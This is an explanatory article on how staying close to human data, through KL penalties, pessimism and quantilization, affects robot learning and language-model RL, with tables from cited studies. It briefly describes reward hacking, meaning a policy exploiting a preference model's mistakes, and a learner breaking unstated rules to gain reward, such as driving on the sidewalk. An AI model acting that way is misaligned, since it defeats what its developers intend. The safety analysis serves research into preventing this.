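An exact clone of human play is an imperfect model of people because it makes blunders that good players would avoid. BRBot trained to exploit such a clone, which may explain why it did somewhat worse than Diplodocus. A model that combines human habits with some planning gives the agent more realistic partners and opponents. In this setting, staying close to human behavior helps the agent predict other people as well as avoid errors where data is sparse.

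### Early results with robot demonstrations

The first large comparison on robot data from human operators gave discouraging results for offline reinforcement learning. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of people steering robot arms remotely. Some datasets had 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, and others had 300 by six operators of different skill. For comparison, the study also included data from programs at various stages of training. The learners received a reward for completing the task.

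The table gives success rates in percent for simulated tasks. "Cloning with memory" uses a network that takes recent observations into account, while the other methods use only the current one.

| Task and data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, data from programs | 65 | 71 | 91 | 64 |
| Move a can, data from programs | 65 | 69 | 75 | 1 |
| Move a can, one experienced operator | 95 | 100 | 89 | 38 |
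| Put a nut on a rod, one experienced operator | 79 | 84 | 50 | 5 |
| Put a nut on a rod, six operators | 53 | 78 | 14 | 1 |
| Hand over a hammer, one experienced operator | 17 | 71 | 7 | 0 |
| Move a can, paired successes and failures | 64 | 70 | 45 | 6 |

BCQ did better than cloning on data from programs but worse on human data, except in the easiest task, where they tied. CQL did badly almost everywhere. For the data in the last row, an operator recorded one success and one deliberate failure, in which the can landed outside the bin, from each of 100 starting positions. Both reinforcement learning methods did worse than the clone on this data, even though a clone copies successes and failures alike and a learner with rewards should easily tell them apart.

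These learners didn't reach even the lowest of the four levels, because using reward made them perform worse than cloning. An overly strong penalty is unlikely to be the reason, since it should make a learner behave like a clone and score about as well as one. The cloned policies were trained on the same recordings, so limited data can't be the whole explanation. This points to poor value estimates or unstable training.

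Memory also matters, because human operators don't act only on what they see at the moment. This explains why cloning with memory did so well, but not why BCQ lost to cloning without memory. IRIS, which combines memory with value estimates, scored highest on the paired data, at 75%. Tuning may also have affected the results, since Kumar and colleagues later got CQL to roughly match cloning on other human recordings.

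### Robots that work faster than their operators

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. It usually learns by cloning demonstrations from human operators, so it also copies their pace. According to *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026), that pace is slow because operators have to cope with hardware limits and delayed feedback. A robot can therefore work faster than its operator without being better than a person who does the task by hand.

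Changing the timing of recorded demonstrations before training can speed up a robot. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) reports that this made robots faster and, in some tasks, more successful, possibly because a shorter task leaves less time for errors to build up. With a later method, *RePace* (2026), a robot arm completed three tasks in 38% to 49% less time. It succeeded in 65 of 96 trials, compared with 69 at the original speed. These results compare the faster robots with policies trained to imitate the original recordings, not directly with the human operators.

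Choosing faster demonstrations may speed up a robot much less than changing the demonstrations' timing. In simulated tests, *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) found that a clone trained on a filtered set of recordings moved only 1.07 times as fast as an ordinary clone, while a policy trained on retimed recordings moved about 2.4 times as fast.

Retiming can produce movements faster than any in the data without new practice by the robot, so it can exceed the best covered policy in speed. This is possible because the researchers assume that a movement that worked at one speed will also work at a higher one. The data can't confirm this assumption, and *Realtime-VLA V2* warns that the robot and its surroundings may behave differently at higher speeds.

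Other robots got faster through practice. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) kept a cloned model fixed and trained a small network to adjust its movements on a real robot, rewarding success but penalizing large departures from them. After minutes to hours of practice, the robot performed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast, and its success rate at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. It was faster than expert operators in one of the most delicate steps, so the penalty, like the anchor in StarCraft, did not prevent the learner from surpassing the best demonstrators there, at least in speed.

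### Robots that succeed more often than their operators

*RL-100* (2025) reports that its robots succeeded more often and finished faster than human operators across eight real-world tasks, again after reinforcement learning on real robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment that makes the source of such gains easier to see. Up to 96 two-armed robots shared what they learned about five tasks, such as folding a shirt or packing a phone with its accessories. The researchers tested each policy 120 times per task on two robots that had not contributed any training data. Six human operators together also did each task 120 times.

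| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Clone of human demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Human operators | 80.6% |
| Clone after further training on human corrections | 81.0% |
| Corrected clone after one round of offline reinforcement learning | 85.8% |
| Corrected clone after repeated training on the robots' own successes | 97.3% |

The first cloned policy performed far worse than the operators. People then took over from robots that were going wrong, and training on these corrections brought the policy to about the level of the average operator, even without rewards. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such situations, so the lack of data on them explains much of the original gap.

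To get well beyond that level, the robots practiced on their own. People labeled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, but gave no further demonstrations or corrections. The policy learned by imitating the successful attempts, especially the parts of them that resembled the moments before a failure. The robots then made new attempts with the updated policy, and the process repeated. Over repeated rounds, the policy can move far from the original demonstrators, as it can under a KL penalty whose reference is updated each round.

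The final policy had a higher success rate than the operators as a group on all five tasks. On phone packing, it succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the operators. Each operator made only 20 attempts per task, which is too few to compare the policy precisely with the best operator.

The offline method in the table also outperformed the average operator by about five points, but it learned from the robots' own attempts as well as human demonstrations and corrections, so it didn't surpass people using human data alone. Its results varied by task. On phone packing, it succeeded 75.0% of the time, which matched the operators but was below the 79.2% of the policy it started from.

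The experiment doesn't show how much of the offline method's shortfall comes from its caution, because the best method differed from it in several ways, including training on repeated rounds of new data and not needing to estimate values. The amount of new experience also mattered. With eight robots, the repeated training made the policy worse than its starting point on two tasks. On phone packing, success rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96.

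## Does a penalty for leaving the reference model limit what language models can do?

Many developers of language models use the same kind of KL penalty as the offline methods described earlier. They take a model that has learned from human text, reward it for good answers, and penalize it for moving away from its starting point. In the one direct comparison below, the penalty makes training less effective. But the answers a model samples during training seem to limit it more than the penalty does, and models probably lose some solutions they could find before, even without a penalty.

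### How far the analogy goes

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible token. Developers first train the model to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then usually fine-tune it to imitate good answers. The *reference model* is typically a frozen copy from this stage. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model receives a reward for each complete answer and is penalized for its KL divergence from the reference. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, programs often estimate the penalty by comparing the two models' log-probabilities for each token, so the penalty is spread over the answer while the reward comes at the end.

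Unlike an offline learner, the model tries new answers during training and sees how they score, so it can correct its overestimates. The scores are especially reliable in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where a program checks the answers to math or coding problems. In the commuters' example, the learner could drive to the bridge to see whether it is open.

The reference model also does more than reproduce what people did. It can write sentences that nobody has written, and some reference models were trained partly on other models' answers.

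Finally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a KL penalty completely rules out only answers to which the reference model gives zero probability. Language models normally give every token a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite answer is therefore possible in principle, although many correct answers are so unlikely that they would practically never appear.

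Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per nat. By the earlier formula, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(100), or about 10^43. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the best policy would solve it almost every time, for a total penalty of only about 0.21.

But the penalty adds up over a long answer. Suppose a solution requires 40 decisions in a row, and the reference model makes each one correctly a tenth of the time. The reference model then produces the whole solution with probability 10^−40, but the best policy still finds it almost every time. With 50 such decisions, the penalty would exceed the reward, and the success rate would stay close to zero. At a penalty of 0.001 per nat, the limit on the number of decisions would rise to more than 400.

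A model would never find a solution with a probability of 10^−40 by chance. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, the difficulty of sampling a correct solution therefore limits the model long before a penalty of this size does. The penalty matters more when a model improves gradually, using what it learns on easier problems to solve harder ones, because the model can then move very far from the reference model over a long training run.

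### Who keeps the penalty

Developers usually keep the penalty when the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences, because without it the policy could exploit that model's mistakes. In this setting, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference to a more recent version of the policy worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

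Use of the penalty varies more when a program checks the answers. A common method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Its standard form includes a KL penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO.

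ByteDance dropped the penalty in *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point and doesn't need to be held close to it. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, also dropped the penalty. NVIDIA's ProRL, which trains models for unusually long periods, kept it but reset the reference model from time to time. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also kept the penalty, in a method that has no answer key and rewards the model when its answers agree with each other.

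The companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish their training settings, so outsiders can't tell which of them use a penalty or how strong it is.

Training without a penalty still limits how fast a model can change. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that DAPO sets its upper clipping limit at 0.28, so training stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.28 times its value at the start of the round. At that rate, a token's probability could still rise from 1% to nearly 100% in about 19 rounds. Like the moving reference described earlier, the limit slows the policy down without tying it to its starting point.

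Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that learning from the model's own samples also keeps each update small, with or without a penalty. They compared two models trained on math from the same 8-billion-parameter base, one with GRPO and one with DAPO. In both, about 80% of the stored weights were unchanged after training, although rounding hides many small changes.

### A direct test of the penalty

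Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, trained each of three models twice with GRPO, once without a penalty and once with a penalty coefficient of 0.01. The table shows average scores in percent on five math benchmarks. "One attempt" is the average accuracy of a single answer. "Many attempts" is *pass@k*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples, where k is 16 for the two larger benchmarks and 256 for the others.

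| Model | Measure | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One attempt | 22.4 | 42.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Many attempts | 71.9 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One attempt | 27.7 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Many attempts | 77.0 | 76.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | One attempt | 18.8 | 25.1 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Many attempts | 55.1 | 43.8 | 47.0 |

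The penalty lowered accuracy on a single attempt by three to five points, between a fifth and a half of what the models gained from training. But every model trained with a penalty still did better than before training.

When the models had many attempts, the penalty helped two of them and hurt the third. The evidence for harm is weak, because the third model's average would have risen slightly if it had not solved three fewer problems on a single 30-problem test.

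The earlier calculation implies that a penalty of 0.01 should hardly affect the best possible policy, so the loss in accuracy probably comes from how training proceeds. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty works against the reward because it discourages the model from becoming more confident even when its answer is right. When they applied the penalty only to wrong answers, the Qwen math model scored 46.8% on one attempt, about halfway between its scores with the full penalty and with none.

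The runs lasted only 240 steps, so the penalized models might have caught up with more training. Slower learning could also explain why two of them kept more of their ability to solve problems when given many attempts. A comparison at equal single-attempt accuracy would show whether the penalty preserves solutions or just delays their loss.

### Problems gained and lost

Average scores can hide changes in which problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models before and after RLVR on the same problems. They sampled thousands of answers to each problem, up to 8,192 for standard math benchmarks, and counted it as solved if any answer was correct.

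| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some changes are due to chance, because a model can solve a very hard problem in one set of samples and miss it in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL gained 48 problems and lost 175, a difference far too large for chance alone to explain.

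Even so, training made the models much more reliable on most of the problems they could already solve. On hard graph coloring problems, where a model must give connected points different colors, the first version of ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. The original model also solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts, so the training would not help someone who can check that many answers.

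On some tasks, ProRL did better than the original model with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the original model 40%.

ProRL used a KL penalty, so these results alone can't rule out the penalty as the cause. Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with DAPO and compared it with a copy trained to imitate worked solutions to problems from the same dataset. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model lost more problems than it gained on four of six benchmarks. On the three largest benchmarks, it gained 43 and lost 107, while the imitation-trained copy gained 92 and lost 45.

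The study doesn't state whether its DAPO runs included a KL penalty, but the published DAPO method has none. If the researchers followed that method, something other than the penalty caused the losses. The comparison with imitation doesn't identify the cause either, since worked solutions can teach a model approaches it would rarely find by itself.

In another DAPO run, the losses grew during training. On a set of Olympiad problems, the model had lost 22 and gained 13 after 30 steps. By step 300, it had lost 61 and gained 5. Wu and colleagues caution that they compared complete training methods, so finding the cause would require tests that change one component at a time.

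### How training can make correct answers disappear

In theory, a KL penalty should not make a model lose correct solutions. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. Suppose the reference model uses three correct methods 6%, 3% and 1% of the time and is wrong the other 90%. With a penalty weight of β = 0.2, the best policy uses them about 57%, 28% and 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that this ideal policy's expected pass@k is at least as high as the reference's for any k.

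Without the penalty, always using the first method earns as much reward as mixing all three, so the reward does nothing to preserve the mixture. Training then favors the most common method.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer A 60% of the time, the correct answer B 1% of the time and a wrong answer 39% of the time. The average reward is 0.61. In basic policy-gradient training, each answer has a score that determines its probability. On average, one step changes this score in proportion to

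probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward).

This is 0.234 for A but only 0.0039 for B. After one step of size 1, A's probability is 70.5% and B's has fallen to 0.93%, even though B is correct. The success rate has risen from 61% to 71%. In practice, a small group of samples will usually miss B, and B then becomes rarer whenever the model is rewarded for A.

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied such losses in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could measure the share that a model finds in 320 attempts.

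One model was trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Between steps 50 and 275, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of solutions it found fell from 34% to 11%. In a separate series of models trained with GRPO, accuracy rose from 12% to 43% while the share of solutions found fell from 47% to 27%.

The PPO model seems to have mostly stopped choosing some first steps, even though it could still complete solutions from them. When the researchers supplied only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", the model completed a solution with that start 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the hint. Its success rate with the hint had risen from 11% to 21% during training.

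Zhou and Li report that a model trained by imitation kept more than twice as much coverage, so the loss isn't inevitable. A small hint may also bring back an ability that seems lost, so low coverage on a benchmark doesn't prove that training has erased it.

A penalty could help by preserving the reference model's alternative answers, but Dymetman explains why this may fail in practice. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference with all its wrong answers removed and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, in which case training produces a different one.

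In Dymetman's example, the reference model gives five answers, three of them correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer on 88% of its attempts. The second scores higher on the KL-penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.064, so a weak penalty can lead a model to concentrate on a few answers, even though the ideal policy would keep them all. On this account, dropping the penalty would worsen the loss of alternatives.

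*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) examines the related choice of what to reward in training. *Sharpening* means concentrating probability on solutions the model already finds easily. Ordinary training encourages this because raising the success rate from 90% to 100% on an easy problem earns as much reward as raising it from 0% to 10% on a hard one, and is usually much easier.

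They work out the best policy when training rewards pass@k instead of the success of one attempt. It is the same as ordinary training with a different penalty for each problem:

β / ( k · (1 − p)^(k−1) ),

where p is the success rate that the best policy reaches on that problem. The penalty is therefore stronger on easy problems and weaker on hard ones.

Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. The best policy under ordinary training solves them 88% and 7% of the time. If training rewards pass@8 instead, the best policy solves them 52% and 20% of the time. How much the same β limits progress on a hard problem therefore depends on what the training rewards.

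### What a few samples can show

Developers sometimes present problems that a model failed before training and solved afterwards as evidence of a new ability. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the number of attempts before training. If a model fails a problem in eight independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 8,192 failures, the upper limit is about 0.04%.

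Wu and colleagues' results on a set of dice puzzles show how misleading eight attempts can be.

| Attempts per puzzle | Original model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 8 | 2% | 92% |
| 128 | 32% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 54% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

The original model could solve all of the puzzles, but some only very rarely, so with eight attempts it looks as if ProRL had learned to solve puzzles that were almost entirely beyond the original model.

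ProRL's developers argue that long training can extend a model's abilities, especially in areas where the original model had little training. A few tasks in Wu and colleagues' tests support this. In boxnet, a planning task, ProRL solved 49% of the problems with 16,384 attempts per problem, while the original model solved 35%. In a graph-coloring task with 20 points, ProRL solved every problem within eight attempts. The original model failed almost all of them in eight attempts and solved 90% with 4,096. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model better at combining skills it already had, or at writing its answer in the required form. They had already adjusted the scoring to accept many of the original model's formatting errors, so format probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

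Large numbers of attempts can instead overstate what the original model can do. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 8,192 attempts. Language models don't guess every number equally often, but some of the original model's rare successes may be luck. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may accept correct answers without checking the reasoning, and they cite other work in which RLVR looks better when the reasoning also counts.

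These tests also exclude the least likely tokens at each sampling step, which could hide rare solutions that a trained model can still produce. However, Zhou and Li found the same loss of breadth in Countdown at several cutoffs, so this exclusion is unlikely to fully explain the loss.

Matrenok and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that gains that shrink as k grows point to sharpening, while gains that last at large k show that the model can reach correct answers to more problems. But they add that even lasting gains don't prove that the model has found a strategy outside its original distribution.

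Drawing only a few samples has a more direct effect during training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, a group of eight answers has less than a 1% chance of containing a correct one. When every answer in a group fails, GRPO has no better answer to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model toward the reference.

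Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether different samples would help in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*. During training, they added short hints to the questions, such as the name of a mathematical technique ("Generating functions"). A small language model wrote the hints without having to solve the problems. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average single-attempt accuracy on five math benchmarks.

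| Training method | Answers sampled per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.2% |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.0% |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% |
| Training with hints | 8 | 48.9% |

With hints and eight answers per question, the model did as well as it did with GRPO and 32 answers. The training objective with hints had no KL penalty, so the improvement can't come from loosening one. The method also changed how the model learned from its answers, so the hints may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a model can miss useful solutions because it doesn't try them often enough. An offline log imposes a similar limit, but here the model can collect more data or change how it searches.

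### Proofs that no human had found

The studies above used published training methods and tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them much smaller. Much stronger models have since solved a mathematical problem that no person had solved. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, because local smoothing implies it. That conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians did not prove it in three dimensions until 2025.

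No person had written a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, so the models did something none of their demonstrators had done. Learning first from human text therefore doesn't confine a model to human level, at least in mathematics. The proof is stronger evidence of this than a higher benchmark score would be, because the problem had been open since 1991.

It is harder to say which of the higher levels in the commuters' example this corresponds to. A new proof may be a very long and unlikely combination of steps that mostly resemble steps in human mathematicians' papers, just as the 40-minute trip combined roads that Ann and Ben had already driven. It could also contain ideas with no close precedent, and we can't tell whether it does just from knowing that the proof is correct.

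We also can't tell from the proof how much a KL penalty limits a model. OpenAI has not published most of the relevant training settings, and it may have used a fixed penalty, a moving reference or no penalty. If there was a penalty, it was loose enough to allow this result, though the models might have found the proof sooner without it. We can't infer how much a penalty would have hurt performance if OpenAI didn't use one. To find out, developers would have to train the same model with and without the penalty, as Wang and colleagues did, but for much longer and on problems that people haven't solved.

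## What protection does staying close to human data give?

A reward rarely includes everything that people care about. In the commuters' example, the reward counts only minutes, so a learner free to try anything might save time by driving on the sidewalk. A learner that keeps to what the drivers did won't do this if none of them drove on the sidewalk. Pessimism can therefore protect against a wrong reward as well as wrong estimates, and it can sometimes prevent disasters that nobody thought to penalize.

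### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline learners after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm that judges a policy by an unfavorable estimate that still fits the data. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. The hopper and the walker are simulated robots that must move forward without falling, and the half-cheetah is a running robot whose attempts all last the same amount of time.

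| Data | Behavior policy | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium skill | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium skill | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

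In the first row, the learners with wrong rewards scored about twice as high as the behavior policy that produced their data. They also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps in an attempt, while the behavior policy fell after 457 steps on average.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the following problem:

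maximize the reward in the log, subject to never leaving the data support.

The proof uses the fact that such a learner must do reasonably well under every reward function that matches the logged rewards wherever there is data. One of these functions heavily penalizes each step outside the support, so the learner avoids actions that would take it there, even many steps later. A behavior-cloned policy does not account for these later effects and may copy a common action that leads outside the support.

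Suppose the negated reward is −1 for every step that the hopper stays up, with a discount factor of 0.99. Hopping forever is then worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. A learner that values unknown situations at 0 would fall as soon as possible. A learner that values them at −200 would keep hopping, because even an endless series of bad rewards is worth −100, which is better than −200.

This works only if the data contains no falls, so Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls whenever they used wrong rewards. With the true reward, removing them had little effect on ATAC's score, which was 88.1 without the falls.

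To score highly, the hopper has to move forward as well as stay up. In the first dataset, however, the score is almost proportional to the length of the attempt, so a policy that stays up for long usually also moves well. Li and colleagues say that such data have a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and comes close to maximizing the wrong reward also does well by the true reward. The bias can arise because people cut bad attempts short. It also arises if the demonstrators always act optimally, because a policy can then stay within the data only by doing as they did. A pessimistic learner can therefore do well if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias.

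The half-cheetah data mostly lack this bias, because bad attempts last as long as good ones. The wrong rewards gave about the same scores as cloning on the medium-skill data, but much lower scores on the mixture of medium and expert data.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) also did badly on the medium-skill walker data, where it scored 81.4 with the true reward but between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. The wrong rewards may not be the cause, since CQL scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the researchers had removed the falls.

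The results depend partly on information that an offline learner wouldn't have. For each dataset and each reward, the researchers tried up to four settings and kept the one that scored best by the true reward. The data also came from programs, so the experiments don't show how often human records have a positive bias.

### Why wider coverage weakens the protection

The two hopper datasets differ in how varied their behavior is. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5 on data from many policies and 84.8 on data from one policy of medium skill. With the negated reward, it scored only 48.1 on the more varied data, compared with 91.5 on the medium-skill data. The more varied data contain both better and worse ways to stay up, and the learner needs the reward to tell them apart.

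Pessimism limits the learner to policies that its data support. Adding data without removing any keeps all of those policies available and adds new ones, so the range from the worst policy to the best can widen but not narrow. Wide coverage therefore gives a learner more room to surpass its demonstrators, but also to follow a bad reward. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt when no good reward is available, although the field usually assumes that more varied data are better.

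### An agent that asks before doing something new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that keeps learning while it acts, with a human or a policy already known to be safe as its mentor. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world based on what it has seen. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, called here its pessimism level. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

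Suppose the usual road scores 0.6. The agent gives 70% probability to a model in which the unused bridge is fast and scores 0.9, 25% to one in which it is slower and scores 0.7, and 5% to one in which it collapses and scores 0. At a pessimism level of 90%, the agent considers only the first two models. The bridge scores at least 0.7 in both, so the agent crosses it. At 99%, the agent also considers the third model, so it stays on the road.

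An agent like this might never learn anything new, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities. It then calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

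Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy approaches at least the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as an explosion at a plant that the agent runs. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most

(1 − pessimism level) / w.

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to a model that is identical to the real world except that all rewards after the event are zero. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the real world. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering it, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor, who might still cause the event.

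The designers don't have to describe the event or think of it in advance. But the agent's models must be able to compute whether it has happened, and the real world must be among the models. The pessimism level may also need to be extreme. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a pessimism level of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest putting the mentor in charge for a long initial period, so that the agent starts with more belief in accurate models.

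This agent would need too much computation to run in a complex world. Its performance guarantee also holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

### Does more pessimism leave less room to exceed the mentor?

As the pessimism level approaches 100%, so does the probability that the agent avoids every action the mentor would never take. The safety theorem covers every unprecedented event in its scope, good or bad, including both the first crossing of a bridge and the first explosion.

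An agent that chooses only among actions the mentor takes will do at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and it can do better. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads" for a reward of 1 and "tails" for 0.5. The mentor averages 0.75. At any pessimism level below 100%, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it earns more than the mentor.

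A stronger KL penalty, by contrast, would pull the policy closer to the mentor's, as in the side road example. With a penalty of 0.5 per nat, the best policy chooses heads 73% of the time, and with 5 per nat, only 52%. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether more pessimism would also pull their agent closer to the mentor, and the example shows that it doesn't.

More pessimism can still slow the agent down. Suppose a model that wrongly predicts bad outcomes starts with a probability of 1%, and each observation halves it. An agent with a pessimism level of 98% can ignore this model from the start, while one at 99.999999% needs about 20 observations first. For familiar actions, extreme pessimism may therefore cause only a short delay. But if a model wrongly predicts bad outcomes only for the bridge, trips on other roads provide no evidence against it. The agent might also learn little about actions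 that the mentor rarely takes, since it asks for help less and less often.

### Choosing at random from the best human actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simpler way to limit the risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method, *quantilization*, as ranking actions by expected reward and picking one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. The distribution might give each action the probability that a person would take it. With q = 100%, the method is imitation. As q approaches zero, it always picks the best action that people take.

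With q = 1%, the method discards 99% of the distribution and scales up the rest by a factor of 100. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor either:

Σ Q(a) · harm(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · harm(a),

where D is the trusted distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. If people cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000. The risk is this high only if all the disastrous actions are among the top 1%, which could happen if the reward favors them by mistake. Nobody needs to know which actions are disastrous for the bound to hold.

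The same factor limits the gain. If people succeed at a task once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% succeeds at most once in 100. The table shows how the limits change with q. The last column is for a different task, where people's scores follow a normal distribution.

| q | Highest possible disaster rate | Highest possible success rate on the hard task | Average score, in standard deviations above the human average |
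|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 3.37 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 100% | 3.96 |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible risk by ten, while the average score rises by less and less. So quantilization is a good way to get results that are excellent by human standards. But if a task requires something people do only once in a million attempts, reliable success would take a q so small that the bound on disasters becomes useless.

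In the terms of the earlier theorems, a quantilizer has the highest expected reward of any policy with a concentrability coefficient of at most 1/q. *When to use quantilization* describes each value of q as giving one of the best combinations of measured reward and guaranteed safety. In the earlier log of routes A, B and C, a quantilizer with q = 1% would take B and C equally often and score 0.85, if the recorded averages are right.

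A limit on KL divergence doesn't give the same protection. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from the trusted distribution. But another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats could cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time, because all of its divergence can come from making one rare action common.

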